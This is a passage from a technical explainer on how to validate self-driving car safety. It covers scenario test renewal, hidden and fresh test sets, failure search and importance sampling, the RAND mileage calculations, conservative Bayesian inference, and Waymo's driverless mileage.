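Mileage also has a weakness, because many miles don't test the car. Li and colleagues describe a car that merges at constant speed without looking. Suppose the other vehicle is travelling at the same speed, and the two can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at once. The careless car then avoids a collision whenever their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, and each lucky merge adds to its record of safe miles. Li and colleagues would rather count the conflicts a car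 has met and look at how it resolved them.

Scenario tests have another advantage once failures become very rare, because random driving then almost never exposes a fault. Frankl and colleagues therefore regard tests that look for failures directly as the only realistic way to improve the software further. But those tests can't measure how rare the remaining failures are. Only random testing under real operating conditions can do that, and they consider the amount required infeasible for extremely reliable software.

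## How can a set of tests be kept informative?

A test suite becomes less useful as developers fix the faults it can trigger and the software adapts to the tests. Testers can respond by changing the tests, but a change that helps find new faults may not help estimate how often the car fails.

### New numbers in old scenarios

The easiest way to renew a suite is to keep its logical scenarios, which specify ranges of values, and draw new concrete scenarios from them for each round of testing. A cut-in with a gap of 25 metres one month might have a gap of 27.3 metres the next. A model that has memorised the right response to an exact case then loses its advantage. But new numbers don't create new kinds of situation, so a model that has learned to respond only to white vans will still pass if every cut-in involves a white van.

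Testers also have to decide which values to draw. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose choosing them by risk, measured by how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash. They leave out trivial cases and unavoidable crashes, and test the riskiest remaining cases most densely. To generalize from a limited number of passes to the whole range, they assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and that this holds for a wider set of cases when the one passed is easy.

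Easy cases therefore need few tests. But a car that passes a hard case can still fail an easier one, so testers have to check the assumption for each system.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source system Autoware in simulation on 14 driving skills, and it passed on 6. They derived the risk levels for cut-ins from 11,701 examples in recorded traffic. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases three times each, but hit the pedestrian in 79% of the tests where someone crossed away from a crosswalk.

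### Tests the developers never see

An outside body can keep scenarios secret, run each company's software on them and report only the result. Developers then can't train on the scenarios, so the first result is a fair estimate of how the car handles scenarios of that kind. The 2016 passenger-side crash tests worked similarly, because most manufacturers had not designed their cars for them.

A hidden test set gives less protection each time it is used, because every reported score reveals something about the set. Methods such as the reusable holdout slow this, but it is safest to use each set only once. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails at most one scenario in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure. A company that releases a new version every month would therefore use up 36,000 scenarios a year.

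Track tests cover far fewer cases. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They attached only a satellite positioning receiver to the car, and robot platforms carried a dummy vehicle and a dummy child into its path. The experiment shows that an outside body can test a commercial car without access to its software. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but ten passes rule out only failure rates above 26%. A track test also won't stay secret if the car sends its camera recordings to its maker.

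Testers can instead publish the test and hide only the random draws. In Liu and colleagues' simulated traffic test, the car drives the same route on every lap, but the other vehicles start in different places and behave differently. The researchers say this variation reduces the risk of gaming the test. A developer could still train on the route, and models tested on NAVSIM scored higher on streets they had trained on.

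### New scenarios from the road

A company with cars on the road can draw new scenarios from last month's drives, which will include roadworks and junctions that did not exist when engineers wrote the suite. If the company draws them at random, each kind of situation appears at roughly its natural frequency, so the sample can be used to estimate risk. Selecting moments when the car braked hard is better for finding faults but loses those frequencies. With either method, engineers have to set aside whole drives and places before training, because the same logs usually supply the training data.

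Recorded traffic is also limited because other road users were reacting to what the car did at the time. If a new version brakes a second earlier than the old one, the driver behind keeps to the recorded movement in a replay and may hit the car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

Crash records are another source of test scenarios. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, describes research that rebuilds scenarios from police reports, sketches and videos. The crashes are real, but most involve only human drivers, whose mistakes may differ from those of driving software. Crashes of self-driving cars are much scarcer. Manufacturers had filed 603 reports in California by June 2023. Song and colleagues excluded 67 early reports that were hard to read and 254 in which a person was driving, which left 282.

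### Searching for failures

Most random tests reveal little because the car handles them easily. Fraunhofer describes an alternative, which is to take a test that brings the car close to a failure and try similar tests to see whether one of them causes it. This has become a large field. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 alone.

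In *SCENORITA*, Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) built a search tool and used it to test Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Each scenario places 10 to 30 other road users or obstacles on a detailed map. Each of these has nine values: an identification number, a starting point, a destination, a length, a width, a height, a speed, a type (vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian) and whether it moves. The values stay within realistic limits for each type. A pedestrian, for example, moves at 4.5 to 10.5 km/h.

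After simulating a scenario for up to 30 seconds, the tool gives each road user five danger scores. The collision score is the smallest distance between that road user and the car at any time,

min over t of distance(car at time t, road user at time t),

and a smaller distance means more danger. A cyclist who came within 2 metres of the car is a better starting point for the search than one who came within 8, even though the car hit neither. The other four scores measure how close the car came to speeding, how long it straddled two lanes, how fast it accelerated and how hard it braked.

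The search starts with 30 random scenarios. The tool runs them and selects the most dangerous road users. One road user ranks above another if it is at least as dangerous on all five scores and more dangerous on at least one. When neither ranks higher, the tool favors those that are unlike the rest. It then creates new road users by swapping values between pairs, changes some values at random, and occasionally adds or removes a road user. If a swap produces a pedestrian moving at 50 km/h, the tool replaces the speed with a valid one. It runs the new scenarios and repeats the process for 12 hours.

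Huai and colleagues ran the search five times on each of four Californian maps, for a total of 75,900 scenarios. Apollo broke a rule 5,617 times. After grouping similar cases, the tool counted 1,146 distinct violations, of which 565 were lane changes that took too long and only 62 were collisions. In one collision, Apollo predicted that a slow vehicle ahead would leave the road, so it planned to continue at 30 km/h. It hit the vehicle from behind.

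The tool didn't count collisions in which another vehicle ran into the back of the car or was changing lanes. When the researchers ran the rival tool AV-Fuzzer for 12 hours, all 190 of its collisions were of these kinds. Even with these exclusions, the figure of 1,146 overstates the number of faults. The tool grouped violations separately for each run and partly by location, so one fault could count several times. The search could not find perception faults, because Apollo received the exact positions of all road users.

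Search can also work on commercial software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. They then used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose errors that would cause a collision, rewarding it more for more likely errors. After 1,000 practice runs, the program caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

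The 94.6% measures how well the search works, not how often the truck would crash on a road. The errors were very unlikely, and the failures fell into three patterns. Another method, which repeatedly retrained a generative model on its most dangerous samples, found errors that were much more likely and more varied, but it caused only nine collisions in 300 runs. Four of those were unavoidable because the truck could not physically brake hard enough.

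### Turning dangerous tests into a failure rate

Importance sampling also concentrates on dangerous situations, but it corrects for doing so. Let P(x) be the real frequency of scenario x and q(x) the frequency with which the tester draws it. Each result gets the weight

w(x) = P(x) / q(x),

and the estimated failure rate over n tests is

(w(x₁)F(x₁) + w(x₂)F(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)F(xₙ)) / n,

where F is 1 if the car failed and 0 if it didn't. A scenario that the tester draws 500 times too often counts for 1/500 as much. On average the estimate therefore equals the true rate, as long as the tester has some chance of drawing every scenario in which the car can fail.

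Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 has a very short gap, and the car crashes in 5% of those and in no others. Its crash rate is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000 cut-ins. A tester who simulates 10,000 random cut-ins has a 61% chance of seeing no crash. If the tester makes half of the cut-ins short, about 250 of the 5,000 short ones end in a crash. Each crash is weighted by the share of cut-ins that are short in real traffic divided by their share in the test, which is 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. The weights add up to 0.5, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 20,000, with a standard error of about 6% of that figure. Random sampling would need about 5 million runs to be as precise.

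The estimate can go badly wrong if the car also fails where the tester doesn't expect it to. Suppose it also crashes in one of every 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, which triples the true rate to about 1 in 6,700. There is a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary cut-ins in the test ends in a crash, and the estimate then typically stays near 1 in 20,000. If one does, that crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 4,000. The method is still right on average, but a single estimate can be far off in either direction. The method also depends on knowing the real frequencies. If short gaps are twice as common as the tester believes, the estimated crash rate in the original example will be half the true one.

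Testers have good reason to accept these risks. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that for one simple junction scenario, 707.2 million random simulations produced only 1,028 failures. Another way to reduce the number of simulations needed is subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into more common steps. If one run in 100 brings another vehicle within 5 metres, one in 100 of those brings it within 1 metre, and one in 100 of those ends in a crash, the crash rate is one in a million. Testers can estimate the probability of each step separately, using far fewer runs. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when scenarios have many variables.

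### Traffic that reacts to the car

Importance sampling is also difficult on long drives, because the tester changes other vehicles' behaviour from moment to moment and has to multiply the ratios P/q for all those moments. If a neighbouring car would naturally swerve in one of 10,000 such moments and the simulator makes it swerve in one of ten, each swerve multiplies the drive's weight by 0.001. After many changes, the weights vary so much that a few drives can dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* notes that this variance can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenarios.

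In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Feng and others used dense reinforcement learning to address the problem. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) explains that they removed the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected and trained virtual vehicles only on the dangerous moments. Real self-driving cars then drove on test tracks among these virtual vehicles. The university reported that this reduced the test miles required by 99.99%, so one mile could replace 10,000.

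*TeraSim* (2025) describes an open-source traffic simulator that continues this line of work. Liu and colleagues used the simulator for their 2026 traffic test. At each moment, it takes every manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle might make and multiplies the manoeuvre's natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash. The simulator then makes the vehicle with the highest total more likely to carry out its dangerous manoeuvres and lets the others behave naturally, which keeps the number of altered probabilities small.

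Traffic models trained on recorded driving don't automatically reproduce realistic crash rates, because the recordings contain so few crashes. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each simulated human driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjusted how likely different errors were until the mix of crashes resembled local statistics. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan.

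Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in this traffic, which took 936 hours of computing. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times that of human drivers. The test also exposed a fault that nobody had been looking for. If another vehicle moved slightly into Autoware's path while entering a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

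The crash rate doesn't account for perception errors, because the simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of the other vehicles. Li and colleagues criticise studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates match real outcomes. The comparison with Michigan's crash statistics provides some of that evidence, but it covers only human drivers, so it doesn't show how people would behave around Autoware. The simulator also uses a model of a human driver to estimate which manoeuvres are dangerous. A situation that a human would handle easily therefore gets no extra tests, even if Autoware fails in it, as with the ordinary cut-ins in the example above.

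Some learned traffic models don't try to match how often behaviors occur in real traffic. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) presents an examiner vehicle that confronts the tested car with adjustable aggression. Testers can use it to measure how much aggression each car can handle, but they can't calculate a crash rate from the results unless they know how often real drivers behave that way.

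### What renewal costs

When the tests change, scores from different software versions are no longer comparable. Suppose version 7 passes 96% of January's scenarios and version 8 passes 94% of February's. The software may have got worse, or February's scenarios may have been harder. The team can find out by running version 7 on February's scenarios too, so it has to keep old versions in working order.

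Comparing versions by the number of failures a search finds is even less reliable. Huai and colleagues ran their search five times on the San Francisco map, with the same software and time limit. One run found ten distinct collisions and the other four found one each. If the ten-collision run had tested one version of Apollo and another run had tested the next, a manager might have concluded that the new version had removed 90% of the collisions.

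Search can also find failures that would rarely or never happen on a road. Song and colleagues compared real crashes from the 282 Californian reports with 1,049 synthetic collisions from DeepScenario, a collection made by using search methods to look for dangerous situations for Apollo in a simulated San Francisco.

| Share of collisions | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
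| In the dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

DeepScenario divided its scenarios evenly between sunny and rainy weather, and about half of its collisions happened in rain, which suggests that simulated rain had little effect on Apollo's driving. The low share of real collisions that happened in rain is hard to interpret, because Song and colleagues didn't know how much the companies had tested in rain.

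The match is closer when each combination of attributes counts only once. Of DeepScenario's 24 distinct combinations, 17 had an exact match among the 40 in the Californian reports. But the comparison used only weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. Any rear-end collision on a dry, normal road in clear daylight matches any other, whatever the speeds and distances. The study therefore shows that search can find broad kinds of crash that also happen in reality, though in very different proportions. It doesn't establish that the individual synthetic crashes could happen.

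Even a program that generates new tests can become less informative if cars are trained in it. Anyone can download TeraSim and train a car in it. The car may then learn how TeraSim's simulated drivers make mistakes, and a new random lap would not reveal this because the same program generates it. Feng saw an advantage in using the virtual vehicles for training as well as testing. A team that does both needs a different traffic model, or real driving, for its final test.

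### Three sets of tests for three claims

No single set can serve all of these purposes, so a team is better off with three. The frozen set contains ordinary cases and every failure the team has fixed, and the team runs it on each new version. Passing it is evidence that the new version still handles these cases, which is worth knowing even if they were in the training data, but the pass rate doesn't reliably predict performance on other cases.

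The team uses the fresh sample to estimate safety. They draw it from recent driving in the ODD, either at random or by importance sampling with known weights. They keep it from the developers until the version is final. If the car passes 3,000 independent random scenarios without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most one in a thousand under the test conditions. If the tests run in simulation, the claim about real roads also depends on how faithful the simulator is. After the test, the team retires the sample or adds it to the frozen set.

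The search for unknown faults in the current version should use several methods, since each misses some kinds of fault. A realistic failure proves that a fault exists, but finding none shows only that these methods found nothing with this much computing time. Once developers have fixed a failure, they should add it to the frozen set but never to the fresh sample, where hand-picked failures would distort the frequencies on which the estimate depends.

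## How many miles would it take to show safety by driving?

Real driving presents each situation at its natural frequency and needs no simulator, but the worst failures are very rare. In the United States in 2013, 32,719 people died in traffic over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The simplest way to calculate how far a driverless car would have to travel to show that it is at least as safe is to assume that neither the car nor its surroundings change, and that every mile carries the same small risk whatever happened on earlier miles.

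### A record without deaths

Let F be the probability of a death per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that a car's rate is no higher than F, the tester needs a clean run so long that a car with a rate of F would complete it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

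When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or about −3, so the required mileage is close to 3/F. The earlier figure of 3,000 clean scenarios came from this rule.

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to the American death rate in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the car has to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra pointed out that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks, but that would mean first allowing 10,000 unproven cars onto the roads. Google's test fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Robotaxi fleets have since grown far larger.

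Showing that less serious events are rare takes much less driving, because they are more common than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash would be enough. But a low crash rate doesn't establish a low death rate, since the faults that cause deaths may differ from those that cause minor collisions.

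### As safe as human drivers, or safer?

The safety evidence from 275 million miles of driverless driving depends on the number of deaths, though people sometimes treat the distance alone as proof that a driverless car is safer than human drivers. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, so a fleet with three deaths has only matched them. With two deaths, the fleet's measured rate would be a third lower than the human rate, but at 95% confidence its true rate could still be more than twice the human rate.

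Driving 275 million miles without a death supports the claim that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, but doesn't show how much lower it is. Supporting a claim that the rate is at least 20% lower would take 344 million miles without a death, and for half the human rate, it would take 550 million.

Most cars that are somewhat safer than human drivers would also fail this test. A car with a death rate 20% below the human rate has only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% at half the human rate and 74% at a tenth of it. The formula gives the minimum mileage that could be enough, and only an extremely safe car is likely to pass at that mileage.

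Kalra and Paddock therefore asked two further questions that allow for deaths along the way. One was how far a car must drive for the tester to measure its death rate to within 20%. The random variation in a count of x deaths is about √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x. That error falls to 0.2 after about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the car is as safe as a human driver.

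The other question was how far a car must drive to show that it is safer, if its death rate really is 20% lower. Let H be the human rate and λ the car's rate. Over n miles, human drivers would cause nH deaths and the car nλ, give or take √(nλ). For the car to have an 80% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence, the gap between the two has to be 1.645 + 0.842 times that random variation. Solving for n gives

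n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

which comes to 11.3 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the car about 99.

Published answers to this last question differ. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles, which leaves out the 0.842. After 5 billion miles, a car that really is 20% safer has only an even chance of passing, because bad luck will push its death count too high half the time. The 11 billion figure is therefore the better guide for planning a test. An online article, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, gives 500 billion miles, or 225 years, which is probably a mistake, since the RAND fleet of 100 cars would cover about 5 billion miles in that time.

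The table gives the miles needed for each question.

| What the tester wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with a perfect record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of passing) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

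Mileage figures are easy to misread when they don't specify the type of event, such as deaths or injuries. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* recalls Kalra saying in a talk that proving a car 10% better than human drivers would take hundreds of millions to a billion miles. By the formula above, that is about right for reported injuries, which would require about 720 million miles, but deaths would require 51 billion. The post is right that many people have exaggerated the RAND conclusion. Kalra and Paddock said that test driving alone could not establish driverless cars' safety in terms of deaths and injuries, not that the cars could not be tested at all.

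Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume that the death rate for human drivers is known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. If a driverless fleet takes ten years to complete its test, the human rate it is compared against may have changed by then.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers had this argument about aircraft long before they had it about cars. American aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer could conclude about a program that had run for t₀ hours without failing. If the observer has no earlier opinion about the program, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

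t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer would need to have seen a program run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, to give it an even chance of running for another billion. Likewise, after a car had driven 275 million miles without a death, the observer would be 95% sure that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, but would give it only an even chance of driving another 275 million miles without a death.

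An observer who starts with an opinion can reach a strong conclusion sooner, but mostly because of that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who can run a program for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The tester essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still average 114 years.

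Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, the probability that a program failed on a given input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation target. But the later bugs show up so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

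At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is roughly one death per 3.7 million hours, so the aviation requirement is about 270 times as strict as this road rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stressed that they had never set a fixed limit on what testing could show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can practically collect. They added that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that doubts about whether the test set-up can be trusted then limit the conclusions.

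### Nobody starts from ignorance

The main objection to the RAND calculation is that it considers only the miles driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defended its conclusion but called the calculation less realistic than an approach that includes earlier evidence. He wrote that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives.

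Bayesian statistics can take this into account. The assessor first states how probable each possible death rate is, which is called a prior distribution, and then updates it with the results of the driving. But no assessor can justify a complete distribution. Someone may have good reason to be 90% sure that a car meets its safety target, but no idea how to divide the other 10% among the worse rates. Choosing a mathematically convenient curve adds unchecked assumptions, which can determine the answer when there are few or no deaths in the data.

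In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor states only a confidence θ that the car's death rate is at or below an engineering target ε. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. CBI finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the driving, and gives that confidence as the result.

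Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the death rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε, and the car has driven n miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its weight on just two death rates. The weight θ goes on ε itself, the worst rate that still counts as meeting the target. The remaining 1 − θ goes on a rate just above p, because a car that only barely fails the claim is the hardest to expose by driving. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then

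θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives, very nearly,

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

In the paper's main example, the claim is that the car is as safe as human drivers, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The target, ε, is a hundred times stricter, at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets it. For 95% confidence, the logarithm is ln(0.095 / 0.045), or 0.747. Dividing this by p − ε gives 69 million miles, as the paper reports, which is a quarter of the RAND figure.

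The evidence from those 69 million miles is fairly weak. A car that exactly met the target would complete them without a death 99% of the time, but a car slightly worse than human drivers would also do so 47% of the time. The clean run therefore only about halves the odds that the car is unsafe. That is enough here because the assessor was already 90% confident and needed to reach only 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no test miles.

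The distance grows quickly as initial confidence falls, to about 273 million miles if θ is 50%, close to the RAND figure, and 476 million if θ is 10%. With this method, no amount of driving can support a claim that the death rate is below ε, since the assessor has given no reason to believe it is. Showing that the rate is below a bound only slightly higher than ε takes more miles than the RAND formula requires.

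CBI is more practical where the requirements are looser, as with a vehicle that works only on a closed industrial site. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the vehicle fails at most once per 10,000 miles needs about 830 failure-free miles to claim at most one failure per 1,000 miles, compared with about 3,000 under the RAND formula.

### What one death does to the calculation

A death changes which prior is least favourable. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect. After a run with no deaths, the least favourable assumption is that a car that meets the target only just meets it. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that such a car has a rate of 10⁻¹⁵. Under that assumption, a car that meets the target would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence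 that this car does not meet it.

A death in any given mile is about 11 million times as likely for a car with the human death rate as for a car with a death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. After one death, the assessor therefore needs about 1.56 billion miles with no second death to reach 95% confidence that the car is as safe as human drivers, compared with 69 million miles if there are no deaths. A single death affects the RAND approach much less. Using the standard upper limit for one event, its requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

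This large increase depends partly on the assumed floor. If the assessor could justify a floor of 10⁻¹² instead, the answer would fall to about 920 million miles. The floor is a weak point in the argument because its value greatly affects the required mileage once someone has died, though it has little effect before then.

Zhao and colleagues also considered a car with 43 deaths whose maker wants to claim a death rate 20% below the human one. CBI requires 78.9 billion miles, whereas a standard Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which treats all death rates as equally likely at first, requires 6.4 billion. The paper compares both figures with the RAND report's 5 billion miles, but that distance would show only that a car is safer than human drivers, which is easier than showing that it is at least 20% safer.

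A company might call a first death bad luck and ask to keep testing the same car. The longer the clean record before the death, the stronger the claim it supported, and restoring that claim can take many more miles. For extremely long records, the extra distance approaches 1/ε, about 9.2 billion miles in the example.

### Where the initial confidence comes from

Because the result depends so heavily on θ, the assessor has to justify it with evidence from before the road test. Zhao and colleagues hope to find this evidence mainly in safety subsystems, which watch the learned driving software and can, for example, stop the car. Such a subsystem may be simple enough for engineers to write by hand and check with conventional methods. The assessor would then ask how many similar subsystems, checked in the same way, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Failure-free simulation could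 add to the assessor's confidence.

This suits a car whose safety rests on a simple, separate subsystem. It helps less with an end-to-end model that has no such subsystem, or when the subsystem has to recognise pedestrians, a task engineers usually leave to learned models.

A developer's good record is also limited evidence that its next product will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that succeeded on all n earlier products. If the assessor had no earlier opinion of the method, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the method still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing on the next product. Even this estimate holds only if the new product is of the same kind as the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

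A high pass rate on a worn-out suite is especially weak evidence that a car is good. A test result should raise an assessor's confidence only to the extent that good cars are more likely to achieve it than bad ones. Suppose an assessor thinks a car is equally likely to meet its target or have a serious fault. If a good car passes a fresh suite 99% of the time and a faulty one passes 10% of the time, a pass raises the assessor's confidence that the car is good from 50% to 91%. If the developers have trained the car on the suite and corrected every failure, a faulty car might pass 95% of the time, and a pass would then raise that confidence only to 51%.

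In the example above, a confidence of 91% means the car has to drive about 60 million miles without a death, and a confidence of 51% means about 270 million. An assessor who mistook the worn suite for a fresh one would therefore approve the car after less than a quarter of the necessary miles.

The example favors the fresh suite by assuming that bad cars have faults serious enough for it to expose. A car with twice the human death rate would probably pass most suites, because its fatal errors are far too rare to show up in a few thousand scenarios. Scenario tests alone therefore can't support 90% confidence that a car meets a target of one death per 9 billion miles. Most of that confidence has to come from the car's design and evidence about similar designs.

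### Counting take-overs instead of deaths

Deaths are too rare to show progress from month to month, but disengagements are more common and might be used instead. A disengagement happens when the human supervisor in a test car takes over or the car hands back control. Companies that test cars on public roads with a supervisor at the wheel usually have to report disengagements, and the number per mile tends to fall as the software matures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found that the models, with some correction, could help the company plan its tests.

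Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain why nobody should use such a trend to decide whether a car is safe. One reason is that a disengagement depends on the supervisor as well as the car. Nervous supervisors take over when nothing is wrong, and inattentive ones miss dangers that happen to cause no harm. Better software can make supervisors less attentive, because they come to trust it.

Suppose a car gets into ten dangerous situations per 100,000 miles, and its supervisor takes over in nine of them. A year later, better software has halved the number of dangerous situations to five, but the supervisor reacts in time to only three. Disengagements have fallen by two-thirds, which overstates how much the software improved. The supervised car has become more dangerous, because the situations in which nobody took over in time have doubled from one to two. A company judged by its disengagements also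 has a reason to discourage supervisors from taking over.

The other reason is that a falling trend doesn't mean every update is an improvement. The safety of the current version is what matters, and the latest update may have made it much worse. A model that extrapolates from earlier versions won't reveal this until the next failure. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about conventional software in 1993, warning that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do.

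Zhao and colleagues leave open one possible use for such trends. A forecast based on them could supply some of the initial confidence for CBI if analysts removed the spurious take-overs from the record, added the missed dangers, and showed that the model's "99% confident" forecasts had been right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked forecasts at such high confidence.

### Records that don't say what kind of failure occurred

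CBI is meant to give the most cautious conclusion that fits the evidence, but it accounts only for the evidence the assessor puts in. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) showed that leaving out a detail can make the result far too optimistic.

They studied a safety monitor that checks each move the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor fails if it intervenes on a safe move (a false alarm) or allows a dangerous one. A detailed log records which kind of failure occurred, while a coarse log records only that there was a failure. As in the earlier example, the assessor is 90% sure that the total failure rate meets a target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, this time per decision, and wants 95% confidence in a weaker claim.

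If the monitor never fails, the two kinds of log lead to the same result. After one failure, the assessor asks how many further correct decisions would restore the lost confidence. CBI gives a finite and fairly modest number with the coarse log, but the number can be infinite with the detailed log.

This happens because the assessor has stated a belief only about the total failure rate. That belief allows for a monitor that meets the target and whose rare failures are all missed dangers, never false alarms. Under the worst prior, every monitor that meets the target is of this kind, and none of them could have produced a logged false alarm. A single one therefore reduces the assessor's confidence to zero, and no number of correct decisions can restore it. The problem doesn't show up with a coarse log, because the failure it records might have been a missed danger.

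The number of correct decisions required becomes finite again if the assessor has evidence that even a good monitor sometimes makes each kind of error. Salako and Muhammad assumed that each kind occurs at least once in 10¹⁵ decisions. Under that assumption, after about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, an assessor using the detailed log would need about 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as with the coarse log.

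These figures are illustrative. They count a monitor's decisions rather than miles, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert them into a crash rate for the whole car. The infinite result also comes from an extreme prior that few assessors would hold. But it shows that a cautious method alone can't make up for a vague failure record. When the kinds of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and reporting the lowest confidence.

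They also tested the assumption that failures are independent, on which all the calculations above rely. In their alternative model, the outcome of one decision can affect the next, so an unreliable monitor may make many correct decisions in a row while conditions stay easy. If the assessor had any doubt about independence, confidence at first rose with the number of correct decisions but eventually fell towards zero, because easy conditions became a more likely explanation for a very long clean run than good software. The stronger the initial confidence in independence and in the monitor, the longer the results stayed close to those of the simple model.

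## What do the driverless miles driven so far show?

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its latest figures show that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calls these rider-only miles, but they include miles driven with no one in the car, which is often the case. Six months earlier, Waymo had reported 170.7 million, so its cars drove more than a third of the total in the first half of 2026.

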